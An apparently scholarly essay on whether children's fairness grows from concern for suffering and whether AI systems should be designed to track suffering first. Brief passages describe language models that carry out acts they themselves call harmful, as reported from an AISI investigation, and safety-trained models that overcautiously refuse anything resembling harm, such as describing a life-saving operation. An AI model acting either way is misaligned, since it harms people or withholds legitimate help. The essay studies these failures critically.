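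Heyes (2019) objects in *Is Morality a Gadget?* that infants learn quickly, so an ability that appears early need not be innate. For example, when three-year-olds divide a jointly earned reward equally, psychologists tend to credit a genetic tendency without asking where the children could have learned it. Heyes also questions whether emotional contagion is innate. In one experiment, adults became more likely to smile at a grimace and grimace at a smile after only 16 learning trials.

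These are good objections to claims about innateness, but fairness could be learned and still be separate from concern for suffering. A child might learn to divide things equally much as she learns to take turns.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks that children learn morality from their culture and that moral judgement doesn't need empathy. People condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone it hurts, and someone whose partner cheats her is angry on her own behalf. Parents can teach a child that something is wrong by getting angry or withdrawing affection, even if the child never thinks about the victim. Prinz thinks emotions such as anger and guilt matter more than empathy, which is biased towards people who are close or similar to us.

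Hoffman could accept most of Prinz's examples. A woman who condemns tax evasion without feeling sorry for anyone may have learned to hate cheating as a girl, when she saw a friend cry over a rigged game. The examples are good evidence that people can make particular judgements without empathy, but weaker evidence that they could have learned to make them without it.

The table gives the role each view assigns to concern for suffering or harm and a finding that would count against the view.

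| View | Role in fairness | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | Gives principles of justice their force | Children with little empathy care about fairness as much as other children do |
| Blair | Others' distress marks unfair acts as wrong | People who react weakly to distress still think unfairness is wrong whatever the rules |
| Decety and Cowell | Morality develops from an aversion to harm | Children with no aversion to harm develop a normal sense of fairness |
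| Gray and Schein | Unfair acts are wrong because they have a victim | People condemn unfairness without seeing anyone as harmed |
| Nichols | One of several feelings that can make a rule seem moral | Children who know the rule but feel nothing about it treat it as moral |
| Tomasello | A separate and older motive | Joint work makes children fairer only by making them more sympathetic |
| Moral core | A separate principle | Infants expect equal shares only once they mind about harm |
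| Prinz | Unnecessary | Children with normal anger and guilt but little empathy cannot learn that unfairness is wrong |

### Infants who expect helpers to share

Some infants seem to connect how a character treats others with how it will share. Surian, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *Do Infants Attribute Moral Traits?*, showed 32 Japanese infants, about 15 months old, an animated version of the hill scene. Then either the helper or the hinderer gave two strawberries to a pair of stars, either one to each star or both to the same star.

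When the helper divided the strawberries, infants looked at the unequal outcome for an average of 26.6 seconds and the equal one for 9.4. When the hinderer divided them, infants looked for 16.0 and 17.9 seconds, which is not a reliable difference. The infants seem to have expected the helper to be fair and to have had no expectation about the hinderer. But each average comes from only eight infants.

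Gill and Sommerville (2023), in *Generalizing across moral sub-domains*, found the same pattern with human actors. They tested 56 infants aged 14 to 27 months over Zoom. A woman either helped someone open a box with a toy inside or slammed the lid shut. She then divided six cookies 3:3 or 5:1, so everyone got at least one. In a second experiment, another 56 infants saw the woman divide the cookies before she helped or hindered.

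| What infants saw before | What they saw next | Average looking time |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | Unfair division | 22.5 s |
| Helping | Fair division | 13.5 s |
| Hindering | Unfair division | 15.8 s |
| Hindering | Fair division | 17.4 s |
| Fair division | Helping | 15.7 s |
| Fair division | Hindering | 15.3 s |
| Unfair division | Helping | 21.4 s |
| Unfair division | Hindering | 15.0 s |

In the reversed experiment, infants who had seen the woman divide the cookies unfairly looked longer when she then helped, as if this surprised them. Infants who had seen her divide them fairly showed no difference in looking time. Gill and Sommerville conclude that infants connect helpfulness and fairness in both directions. However, the looking-time difference did not vary significantly between the two groups (p = 0.16), so the evidence that infants infer helpfulness from fairness is weak.

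Gill and Sommerville also suggest that infants infer more from hindering than from unfairness, which would support the view that harm is more basic. They compare effects of 1.07 and 0.82 standard deviations. But the 1.07 comes from infants who had seen the woman help, and the effect for those who had seen her hinder was only 0.18. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the effect of prior behaviour did not differ reliably between the two experiments.

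These scenes show blocked goals and unequal cookies, but nobody in pain. Zeng and colleagues came closer to showing suffering, with a cartoon in which one character chased and hit another until a third stepped in. In their first experiment, infants expected the aggressor to divide strawberries unequally. Twenty-four infants looked longer when it divided them fairly, and seven when it divided them unfairly. In a repeat with 48 infants, the numbers were 19 and 22, so this expectation did not replicate, though the expectation that the protector would be fair did. In the first experiment, infants also expected the victim to be fair, although it had done nothing kind.

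Even a reliable connection of this sort would not show that infants' idea of fairness grows out of concern about harm. An adult may expect a man who is gentle with his dog to tip well, but the adult's idea of a good tip did not come from seeing how people treat dogs. Infants may simply sort characters into nice and nasty and expect the nice ones to behave well in general. Gill and Sommerville also raise the possibility, which they consider less likely, that infants notice only whether someone helps or blocks other people's goals.

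Children's expectations of fairness are connected to loyalty as well as harm. Surian and colleagues report that 25-month-olds change these expectations after someone is disloyal to their group. If a connection with harm showed that fairness came from concern about harm, this finding would equally show that it came from loyalty.

The timing also counts against construction. In Western samples, infants probably expect equal shares by nine or ten months, yet Gill and Sommerville's tests found no connection between helping and fairness at 12 and 13 months. Infants seem to form the two expectations separately and connect them later, whereas they should connect them from the start if fairness grew out of concern about harm. Experience may help them make the connection, since the infants in Zeng and colleagues' second experiment distinguished more clearly between protector and aggressor if they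 had siblings and went to daycare. But the tests at 12 and 13 months were preliminary and could have missed a small effect.

### Does early sympathy predict later fairness?

*Early Sympathy and Social Acceptance Predict the Development of Sharing in Children* (Malti, Gummerum and colleagues, 2012) gives some support to Hoffman's view. The study followed 175 children from age six to nine. The children became much more willing to share things they valued, and the increase was larger among those who had been more sympathetic at six and among those whom other children liked more.

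This suggests that sympathy helps children act on what they already know, since children endorse equal shares from about three. The study cannot show where the idea of an equal share came from, because it began when the children were already years past that age. Sharing more is also not always fairer. A very sympathetic child may give away all her stickers, which is generous but no more equal than keeping them all.

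The evidence linking empathy to judgements of unfairness is weaker. When Ball and colleagues tested three-year-olds, the more empathic children did not rate unfairness as significantly worse, although the result was close to significant. Concern for suffering may therefore affect children's willingness to share more than it affects how they judge people who don't share.

In infancy, the better-studied predictor of fairness is sharing. *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children’s Cognition?* reports that infants who willingly share a favourite toy become more sensitive to unequal division, and that differences in vocabulary do not explain this. The researchers think sharing teaches infants what it is like to be on either side of a fair or unfair exchange. An infant could learn this by giving and getting toys, without anyone being in distress.

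*The Altruism Prioritization Engine* tested the effect of concern more directly than these correlations can, by inducing empathic concern in children and studying how they responded to unequal offers in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses it. This method can show whether concern changes how children respond to inequality, but it cannot show that they needed concern to recognise it. Concern could even work against fairness, if a child accepts an unequal offer because she feels sorry for the person who made it.

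Researchers could instead follow up infants like those in Jerusalem and Munich, whose concern they measured in the first two years, and ask them at age four about chalk and hitting. If early concern predicted judgements about unfairness better than it predicted judgements about pyjamas, Hoffman's case would be much stronger. In 2025, Surian and colleagues were still recommending that researchers study how infants' sense of fairness relates to their concern for others.

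### Autism and psychopathy

If fairness depends on concern for suffering, people with little of that concern should have trouble with fairness. Blair used a similar argument to test his theory of moral judgement. Autistic children often find it hard to work out what other people think, but Blair thought that they still react to other people's distress. He thought that psychopaths, who show little guilt or empathy, react to it only weakly. He therefore expected autistic children to distinguish moral from conventional rules and psychopaths not to. Kelly and colleagues report that studies found both patterns.

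The results for autism suggest that a child can see hitting as wrong without being good at inferring other people's mental states. They do not show that a child can do so without concern for suffering, because autistic children may have a lot of it. In Dunfield and colleagues' small study, autistic children shared less than other children but comforted others about as often. This suggests that concern for suffering is not enough to make a child share, though it could still be necessary.

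The results for psychopathy are less secure. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, Blair's sample was small, and the psychopaths in it tended to say that no breach was acceptable, even if an authority allowed it. This mistake is surprising because someone with no feeling for moral rules might be expected to say that hitting, like wearing pyjamas, is acceptable if an authority allows it. Perhaps they could not tell moral rules from conventional ones, or perhaps, as prisoners, they were trying to sound law-abiding.

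*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* used a forced-choice version of the test to discourage such answers. Among 109 imprisoned offenders, the total psychopathy score did not predict how well they told moral from conventional breaches. Some components of the score did, including the emotional one, as did variables unrelated to psychopathy, such as intelligence. Blair's claim about psychopaths in general therefore failed to replicate in a larger sample. The narrower claim that people with shallow emotions find the distinction harder is still plausible.

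Other tests have also given mixed results. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* cites several studies in which psychopathy did not impair judgements about harming people in standard moral dilemmas, but argues that those dilemmas test abstract principles more than reactions to distress. Better evidence for Blair, cited in *Unfair offers, unfair offenders?*, is that offenders with psychopathy judged accidental harm more permissible than other offenders did, perhaps because the victim's suffering affected them less.

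Little of this research is about fairness. Kelly and colleagues point out that the interviews always asked about schoolyard harms, even when the interviewees were psychopathic murderers. *When the killing has been done*, however, cites evidence that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies care less about both fairness and avoiding harm. Hoffman and Blair would expect this, but so would Prinz, because psychopaths lack guilt as well as empathy.

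The people in these studies may also care less about norms of any kind. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that psychopathy is reliably associated with weaker sensitivity to moral norms, but less reliably with weaker sensitivity to consequences. If indifference to suffering were the whole problem, the link with consequences should be at least as reliable. In *Fairness norm violations in anti-social psychopathic offenders in a repeated trust game*, offenders showed more physical arousal before decisions that favoured themselves, but this was unrelated to their psychopathy scores. Those scores were low by American standards, so a link could still appear among offenders with higher scores.

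Researchers could learn more by asking people with psychopathic traits about hitting, unequal shares and pyjamas, and measuring their empathy, guilt and anger separately. If those with little empathy but ordinary guilt and anger still said that taking more than one's share is wrong even if the rules allow it, that would be strong evidence for Prinz and against Blair. If they condemned unequal shares only when an authority had forbidden them, fairness would seem to depend much more on concern for suffering.

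## Should an artificial system be built to track suffering before fairness?

If children could learn fairness only by first caring about suffering, engineers might do well to teach machines in the same order. The argument for putting suffering first has four premises:

1. Children develop concern for suffering before concern for fairness.
2. They do so because suffering is easier to learn about, or because they build fairness out of concern for suffering.
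3. Whichever of these is true of children is also true of machines.
4. A system with no concern for suffering makes worse mistakes than one with no concern for fairness.

Designers should therefore build artificial systems to track suffering before fairness.

"Before" could mean that designers train a system on suffering first and fairness later, or that they give suffering priority, so that the system relieves suffering whenever the two conflict. The first three premises are about learning, so at most they support training on suffering first. The fourth is about priority rather than child development, so if it is true, it is a reason to give suffering priority even if every child learned about fairness first.

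### How much the children can support

Whether children care about suffering before fairness depends on how concern is measured. American four-year-olds' ratings of wrongdoing support this order, but the age at which children start to protest on other people's behalf does not, and the evidence from infancy is disputed.

There is little evidence that children build fairness out of concern for suffering. More plausibly, suffering is easier for children to learn about because they can see it, but this may not be true for a machine with different senses or none.

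### From "earlier" to "more important"

Even if we set aside how machines learn, neither of the two best-known theories of moral development supports the argument that whatever children care about first must matter most, although the theories differ on nearly everything else.

From the late 1950s, Lawrence Kohlberg asked boys between 10 and 16 about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he cannot afford. Kohlberg was more interested in their reasons than their answers, and sorted the reasons into six stages. Children first reason about punishment, later about other people's approval, and then about law and order. At the highest stage, which very few people reach, they reason from principles of justice that apply to everyone. Kohlberg thought each stage was better than the one before because it could settle conflicts that the earlier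 stage could not. On this view, an idea that arrives early is probably immature, so if concern for suffering came before concern for fairness, that would count in favour of fairness.

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had based his stages on boys and men and had assumed that justice was the goal. People who asked who would get hurt, or who depended on whom, tended to score in the middle of his scale. Gilligan thought this "ethic of care" was as mature as an ethic of justice and that women used it more often, though later research found only small differences between the sexes. In her account, care also develops, from looking after oneself, to putting others first, to caring about both, and she did not value it because it appears early.

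Kohlberg would reverse the inference and rank what develops later above what develops earlier. Gilligan would reject his ranking without accepting the opposite one. Even Kohlberg did not rely on timing alone, since he needed a separate argument that later stages settle more conflicts. If that argument works, it would work just as well for an idea that children acquire at two.

Facts about children could still matter in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* suggests that a conception of justice may be in trouble if it is not psychologically realistic "for human beings like us". That is a reasonable demand on a theory people are supposed to live by, but it doesn't tell us much about a machine, which may easily do things that people cannot.

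### Seeing pain and counting shares

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that machines resemble children in this respect. A child sees pain and must infer unfairness, whereas a program that allocates hospital beds can count the shares from a table but must infer pain. It could use patients' own ratings, their faces or how often they ask for painkillers, but a stoical patient may rate terrible pain as a 4 out of 10 and ask for nothing.

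To judge fairness, the program would need not only to count shares but also to know whether someone's greater need or effort justifies a larger share, which may be as hard to infer as pain. This means that neither concern is easy for a machine, but it gives no reason to expect suffering to be the easier one.

Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, where "that hurts" and "that's not fair" appear in the same novels and forum arguments. In the first year of life, a child can watch people wince but cannot follow a quarrel about sharing, and a language model has no such stage. Writers also often say outright that someone was in pain or felt cheated, so the model has much less to infer.

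### What language models pick up first

Some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can check when it acquires a concept. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers the model computes while processing a sentence. If the probe can separate sentences about harm from neutral ones, those numbers contain information about harm.

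Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes for care, fairness and four other moral concerns on small models from the OLMo family. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one a neutral match, and then tested on new sentences. In the smallest model, the probes for all six concerns reached 100% accuracy in at least one of the 16 layers. Care and fairness were about equally easy to detect. But the test was easy and short, so it could have missed a real difference. A perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of only 79%.

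The probes also show how similarly the model encodes two concerns, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In one of the middle layers, care and fairness scored 0.26, which was also the average for all pairs of moral concerns. Care and loyalty scored 0.25, while six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, averaged only 0.013. The moral concerns therefore have something in common. It may be morality or just emotional charge, which Reblitz-Richardson did not test for. If the model built fairness out of care, one might expect care to be noticeably closer to fairness than to loyalty.

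Reblitz-Richardson tracked the concerns through training by running the probes on 37 early copies of the smallest model. The results are averages over all six concerns, so they do not show whether care came before fairness, but they do limit how large a gap could have remained. Average accuracy rose from chance to 73% after 1,000 training steps and 97% by 5,000. Even if fairness accounted for the entire shortfall at 5,000 steps, its probe would still have been right about 82% of the time. By a rough calculation, the model had by then read half a percent of the text used to train the finished version. A designer who wanted to teach suffering first would have very little time to do it.

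A small head start might also have more to do with words than with concepts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found that probes could pick out sentences with a loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted", after 1,000 steps. They needed about 5,000 when the difference depended on context, such as whether someone lied to their parents to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the timing depends on how accessible the words are. If a probe detected harm before unfairness, the reason might be that "hurt" is an easier word than "unfair". Researchers who count moral words in children's speech face the same problem.

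After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to behave as an assistant. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models already encode five moral concerns separately before this second stage, which then changes how strongly they encode each one. The change varies with how developers train the model, so the strongest concerns in a finished assistant are not necessarily the ones it learned first.

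### Detecting suffering and being moved by it

A probe can show that a model has information about harm, but not that the model acts on that information or uses it to prevent harm rather than cause it.

*AMULED* describes a simulated agent trained to fetch milk as quickly as possible on a grid where it would come across babies, some crying and some asleep. The agent learned the shortest route and ignored the babies. The researchers could change its behaviour by adding a point for each crying baby it went to and subtracting one for each sleeping baby it disturbed. This worked well on the grid, but they warn that such rewards are hard to set for more complex tasks. Even on the grid, the reward doesn't match what most people mean by compassion, because an agent that earns a point per crying baby does best where many babies are crying.

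Language models can have a gap between what they say and what they do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that a model often said an act would be harmful when asked about it separately, but that telling it the target was a real person did not make it less likely to carry out the act. This is a little like children's knowledge–behaviour gap, although the causes may be quite different.

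A model can also avoid harm without weighing it. *CORDA* (2026) tested whether models would follow a given ranking of moral principles in dilemmas. They followed it more readily when the harm came from pulling a lever than in a transplant case, where they would have to cause harm more directly. *CORDA* suggests that safety training may teach models to avoid anything that looks like harm rather than to apply moral principles flexibly. A system trained this way might refuse to describe a painful operation that would save the patient's life.

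Building a system to "track suffering" could mean teaching it to recognise suffering, which language models already do fairly well, or making it give weight to suffering in its decisions. The second task is harder, and the order in which children develop concern for suffering and for fairness gives almost no guidance on how to do it.

### Twelve doses

A system built only to maintain equality seems more dangerous than one built only to reduce suffering, because it could hurt everyone to the same degree without breaking its rule. A system built only to reduce suffering would at least try to help, but it could still go badly wrong.

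Suppose a program has twelve doses of a painkiller, and each dose removes one point of pain. Three patients have 9, 6 and 3 points of pain. The table shows five ways to divide the doses.

| Doses to each patient | Pain left for each | Total pain left | Worst-off patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 5, 2, 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 9, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 |
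| 7, 4, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 |

Dividing the doses equally wastes one, because the third patient has only three points of pain to remove, and leaves 7 points in total. Any division that wastes nothing leaves 6, and there are 22 such divisions if the program cannot split a dose. A program that only minimises total suffering has no way to choose among them, so it might remove all of the first patient's pain and give the third nothing. Only one of the 22, which gives the patients 7, 4 and 1 doses respectively, leaves each of them with 2 points of pain.

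Fairness alone cannot settle the matter either. Equal doses, equal results and doses in proportion to pain (6, 4 and 2) all have some claim to be fair. And a program designed only to equalize results would have no reason to prefer leaving everyone at a pain level of 2 over leaving everyone at 3 and discarding three doses.

A defender of putting suffering first could use fairness as a tie-breaker. The program would find the divisions that leave the least total pain and then pick the fairest, which gives the patients 7, 4 and 1 doses. This works well here, but exact ties are rare outside examples. Suppose the drug works only half as well on the first patient, whose pain is at 9. To minimise total pain, the program should now cure the other two patients with nine doses and give the remaining three to the first, who stays at 7.5. It could instead give the first patient ten doses and the second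 two, leaving the patients at 4, 4 and 3. Many people would prefer this division because nobody is left in severe pain, but a program that uses fairness only to break ties would reject it because the total is 11 instead of 7.5.

The defender could also give severe pain more weight, for example by squaring each patient's score before adding them up. In the original example this selects 7, 4 and 1, with a total of 12, and the next best division scores 14. If pain at 9 is more than three times as bad as pain at 3, squaring just corrects a faulty scale. If the scale was accurate, squaring gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, which is in effect a principle of fair division.

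Which mistakes are worse also depends on the system's job. A program that hands out painkillers is useless if it ignores pain, but a program that screens job applicants mostly needs to treat them fairly. If it tracked only suffering, it might recommend whoever would be most upset by a rejection. I don't see a general answer to which system would be worse, so the fourth premise does not justify a general rule about which to build first.

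### How models weigh the two now

Medical decisions are a natural place to look for the doses problem in real systems. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 language models 208 cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case ended with two medically defensible options that served different values, and the model had to answer with only "A" or "B". When an option served justice, models chose it between 57% and 70% of the time, more often than they chose options that served the patient's health, the patient's own wishes or the avoidance of harm. The justice they chose was mostly equal distribution and less often priority for the neediest.

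The label "equality" is misleading because it suggests a model that gives every patient four doses. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, equality concerns whether a very expensive treatment, such as one costing $2 million a year, is justifiable when it takes up a disproportionate share of the budget. A model may reject such a treatment because the money could help other patients. The cases also cannot show whether a model would put justice or avoiding harm first, because no case that set the two against each other passed the checks on quality and realism.

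The wording of the cases mattered more than the choice of model. A committee made the decision in nearly all the cases about justice. In cases with an option that respected the patient's wishes, the odds that GPT models chose it were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. The apparent preference for justice may therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer as a committee would when the case involves one. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind the current ones.

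Other studies do not find a simple ranking. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes harm prevention and fairness as default limits on what models will do for the sake of loyalty, authority, self-interest or social benefit. The models' priorities shifted from one scenario to the next. In the lever and footbridge dilemmas, the models reproduced the usual human pattern instead of always choosing the option that saved the most lives.

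*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models to choose between patients who needed a transplant. On controversial trade-offs, the models' choices often differed from most people's. For instance, the models often did not weigh a patient's serious crimes against considerations such as having children to support, even where people were willing to. According to the study, philosophers have long criticised strict priorities for ruling out trade-offs between values. A designer who ranked suffering strictly above fairness would be deliberately building in that rigidity.

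### What researchers propose to build

The philosopher Peter Railton wants machines to learn ethics somewhat as children do, but he does not put suffering first. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) describes infants who start with curiosity and a willingness to trust, try to predict the people around them, and gradually work out what those people want and believe. Railton thinks machines could learn similarly, by watching and working with people. For example, a self-driving car in a crowded car park would have to learn when to push forward and when to give way. The machine would not need to feel anything, as long as it could model other people's states and give their goals weight in its decisions.

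Railton's main example from childhood treats the two concerns alike, since three- and four-year-olds will resist an adult's rule if they think it is too harmful or unfair. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he adds that children's moral development keeps pace with their understanding of causes and of other minds. He would like machines to act where well-supported moral theories overlap, without depending on any one of them being true. A fixed ranking of suffering above fairness would conflict with this aim because it would create that kind of dependence.

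Learning to predict people does not by itself lead a system to give weight to their goals, which is a problem for Railton. Confidence tricksters, for example, predict people well but exploit them. Railton replies that people who exploit a community could not build and sustain one, and that intelligent machines should find humans more valuable as partners than as servants. That may be true of people who have something to offer, but a newborn or a dying patient has much less to offer, and concern for suffering matters most for people like them.

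Julia Haas, also a philosopher, starts with fairness. Haas (2020), in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, proposes training agents in a gridworld, a very simple simulated environment where they learn from rewards. Her example is an agent that learns to trade off profit against fair dealing, as people do in economic games. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022), simulated agents learned about fairness by playing the ultimatum game against a computer model of a human player. The game doesn't require anyone to be in pain, so a machine can evidently learn something about fair dealing without first learning about suffering.

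Such agents may learn fairness only shallowly. In the ultimatum game, an agent that wants only money has good reason to make decent offers, because the other player can refuse a stingy one and leave both with nothing. If the other player could not refuse, we should expect the same agent to keep everything. It has the same problem as the agent that fetched the milk, since it acts fairly only when doing so earns it more money.

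Research on artificial empathy comes closest to copying the supposed order in children. The roboticist Minoru Asada has proposed that robots should progress from emotional contagion to more deliberate forms of sympathy, and that a robot with its own sense of pain might come to respond to pain in others. This path resembles Hoffman's stages, including the progression from early contagion to later concern that the Jerusalem study of infants calls into question. It might still be a good way to build a robot, but engineers would have to build one to find out, because they couldn't learn this from a better theory of infancy.

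Two AI researchers have made much broader proposals. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI needs "maternal instincts". According to Egan's CNN article *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*, Hinton expects AI to become much smarter than people, so he thinks attempts to keep it submissive will fail. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to build this technically. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, called Hinton's proposal "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that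 Hinton was still making the proposal in May 2026.

Hinton's argument is about survival and control, and it does not depend on which concern children develop first. But it puts care at the centre, and a mother's care favours her own children over other people's. An AI that looked after billions of people would constantly have to decide whom to help first, and maternal instinct is a poor guide to that even in a family with two children.

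Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that companies should build AI that cares about sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. He argues that people model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves, because that is the most efficient way, and that empathy emerges as a result.

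Unlike the other proposals, this one gives a reason why concern for others might come easily to a machine. But it assumes that the machine will have feelings it can use to model everyone else's, and nobody has shown that it will. Even a machine with such feelings could use them to detect suffering without being moved by it, just as a bully can use his own memories of fear to work out how to frighten someone.

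The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised another objection. If AI systems are sentient, there may eventually be trillions of them, and humans will be a tiny fraction of sentient life. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, and later said that people might not like the results if a very powerful system pursued it "in a very single-minded way". He would also like some cap on how powerful such systems become. Patel's worry is the doses problem on a much larger scale. A system that minimised total suffering might devote nearly all its resources to AI systems, because the total does not account for how much humans are due.
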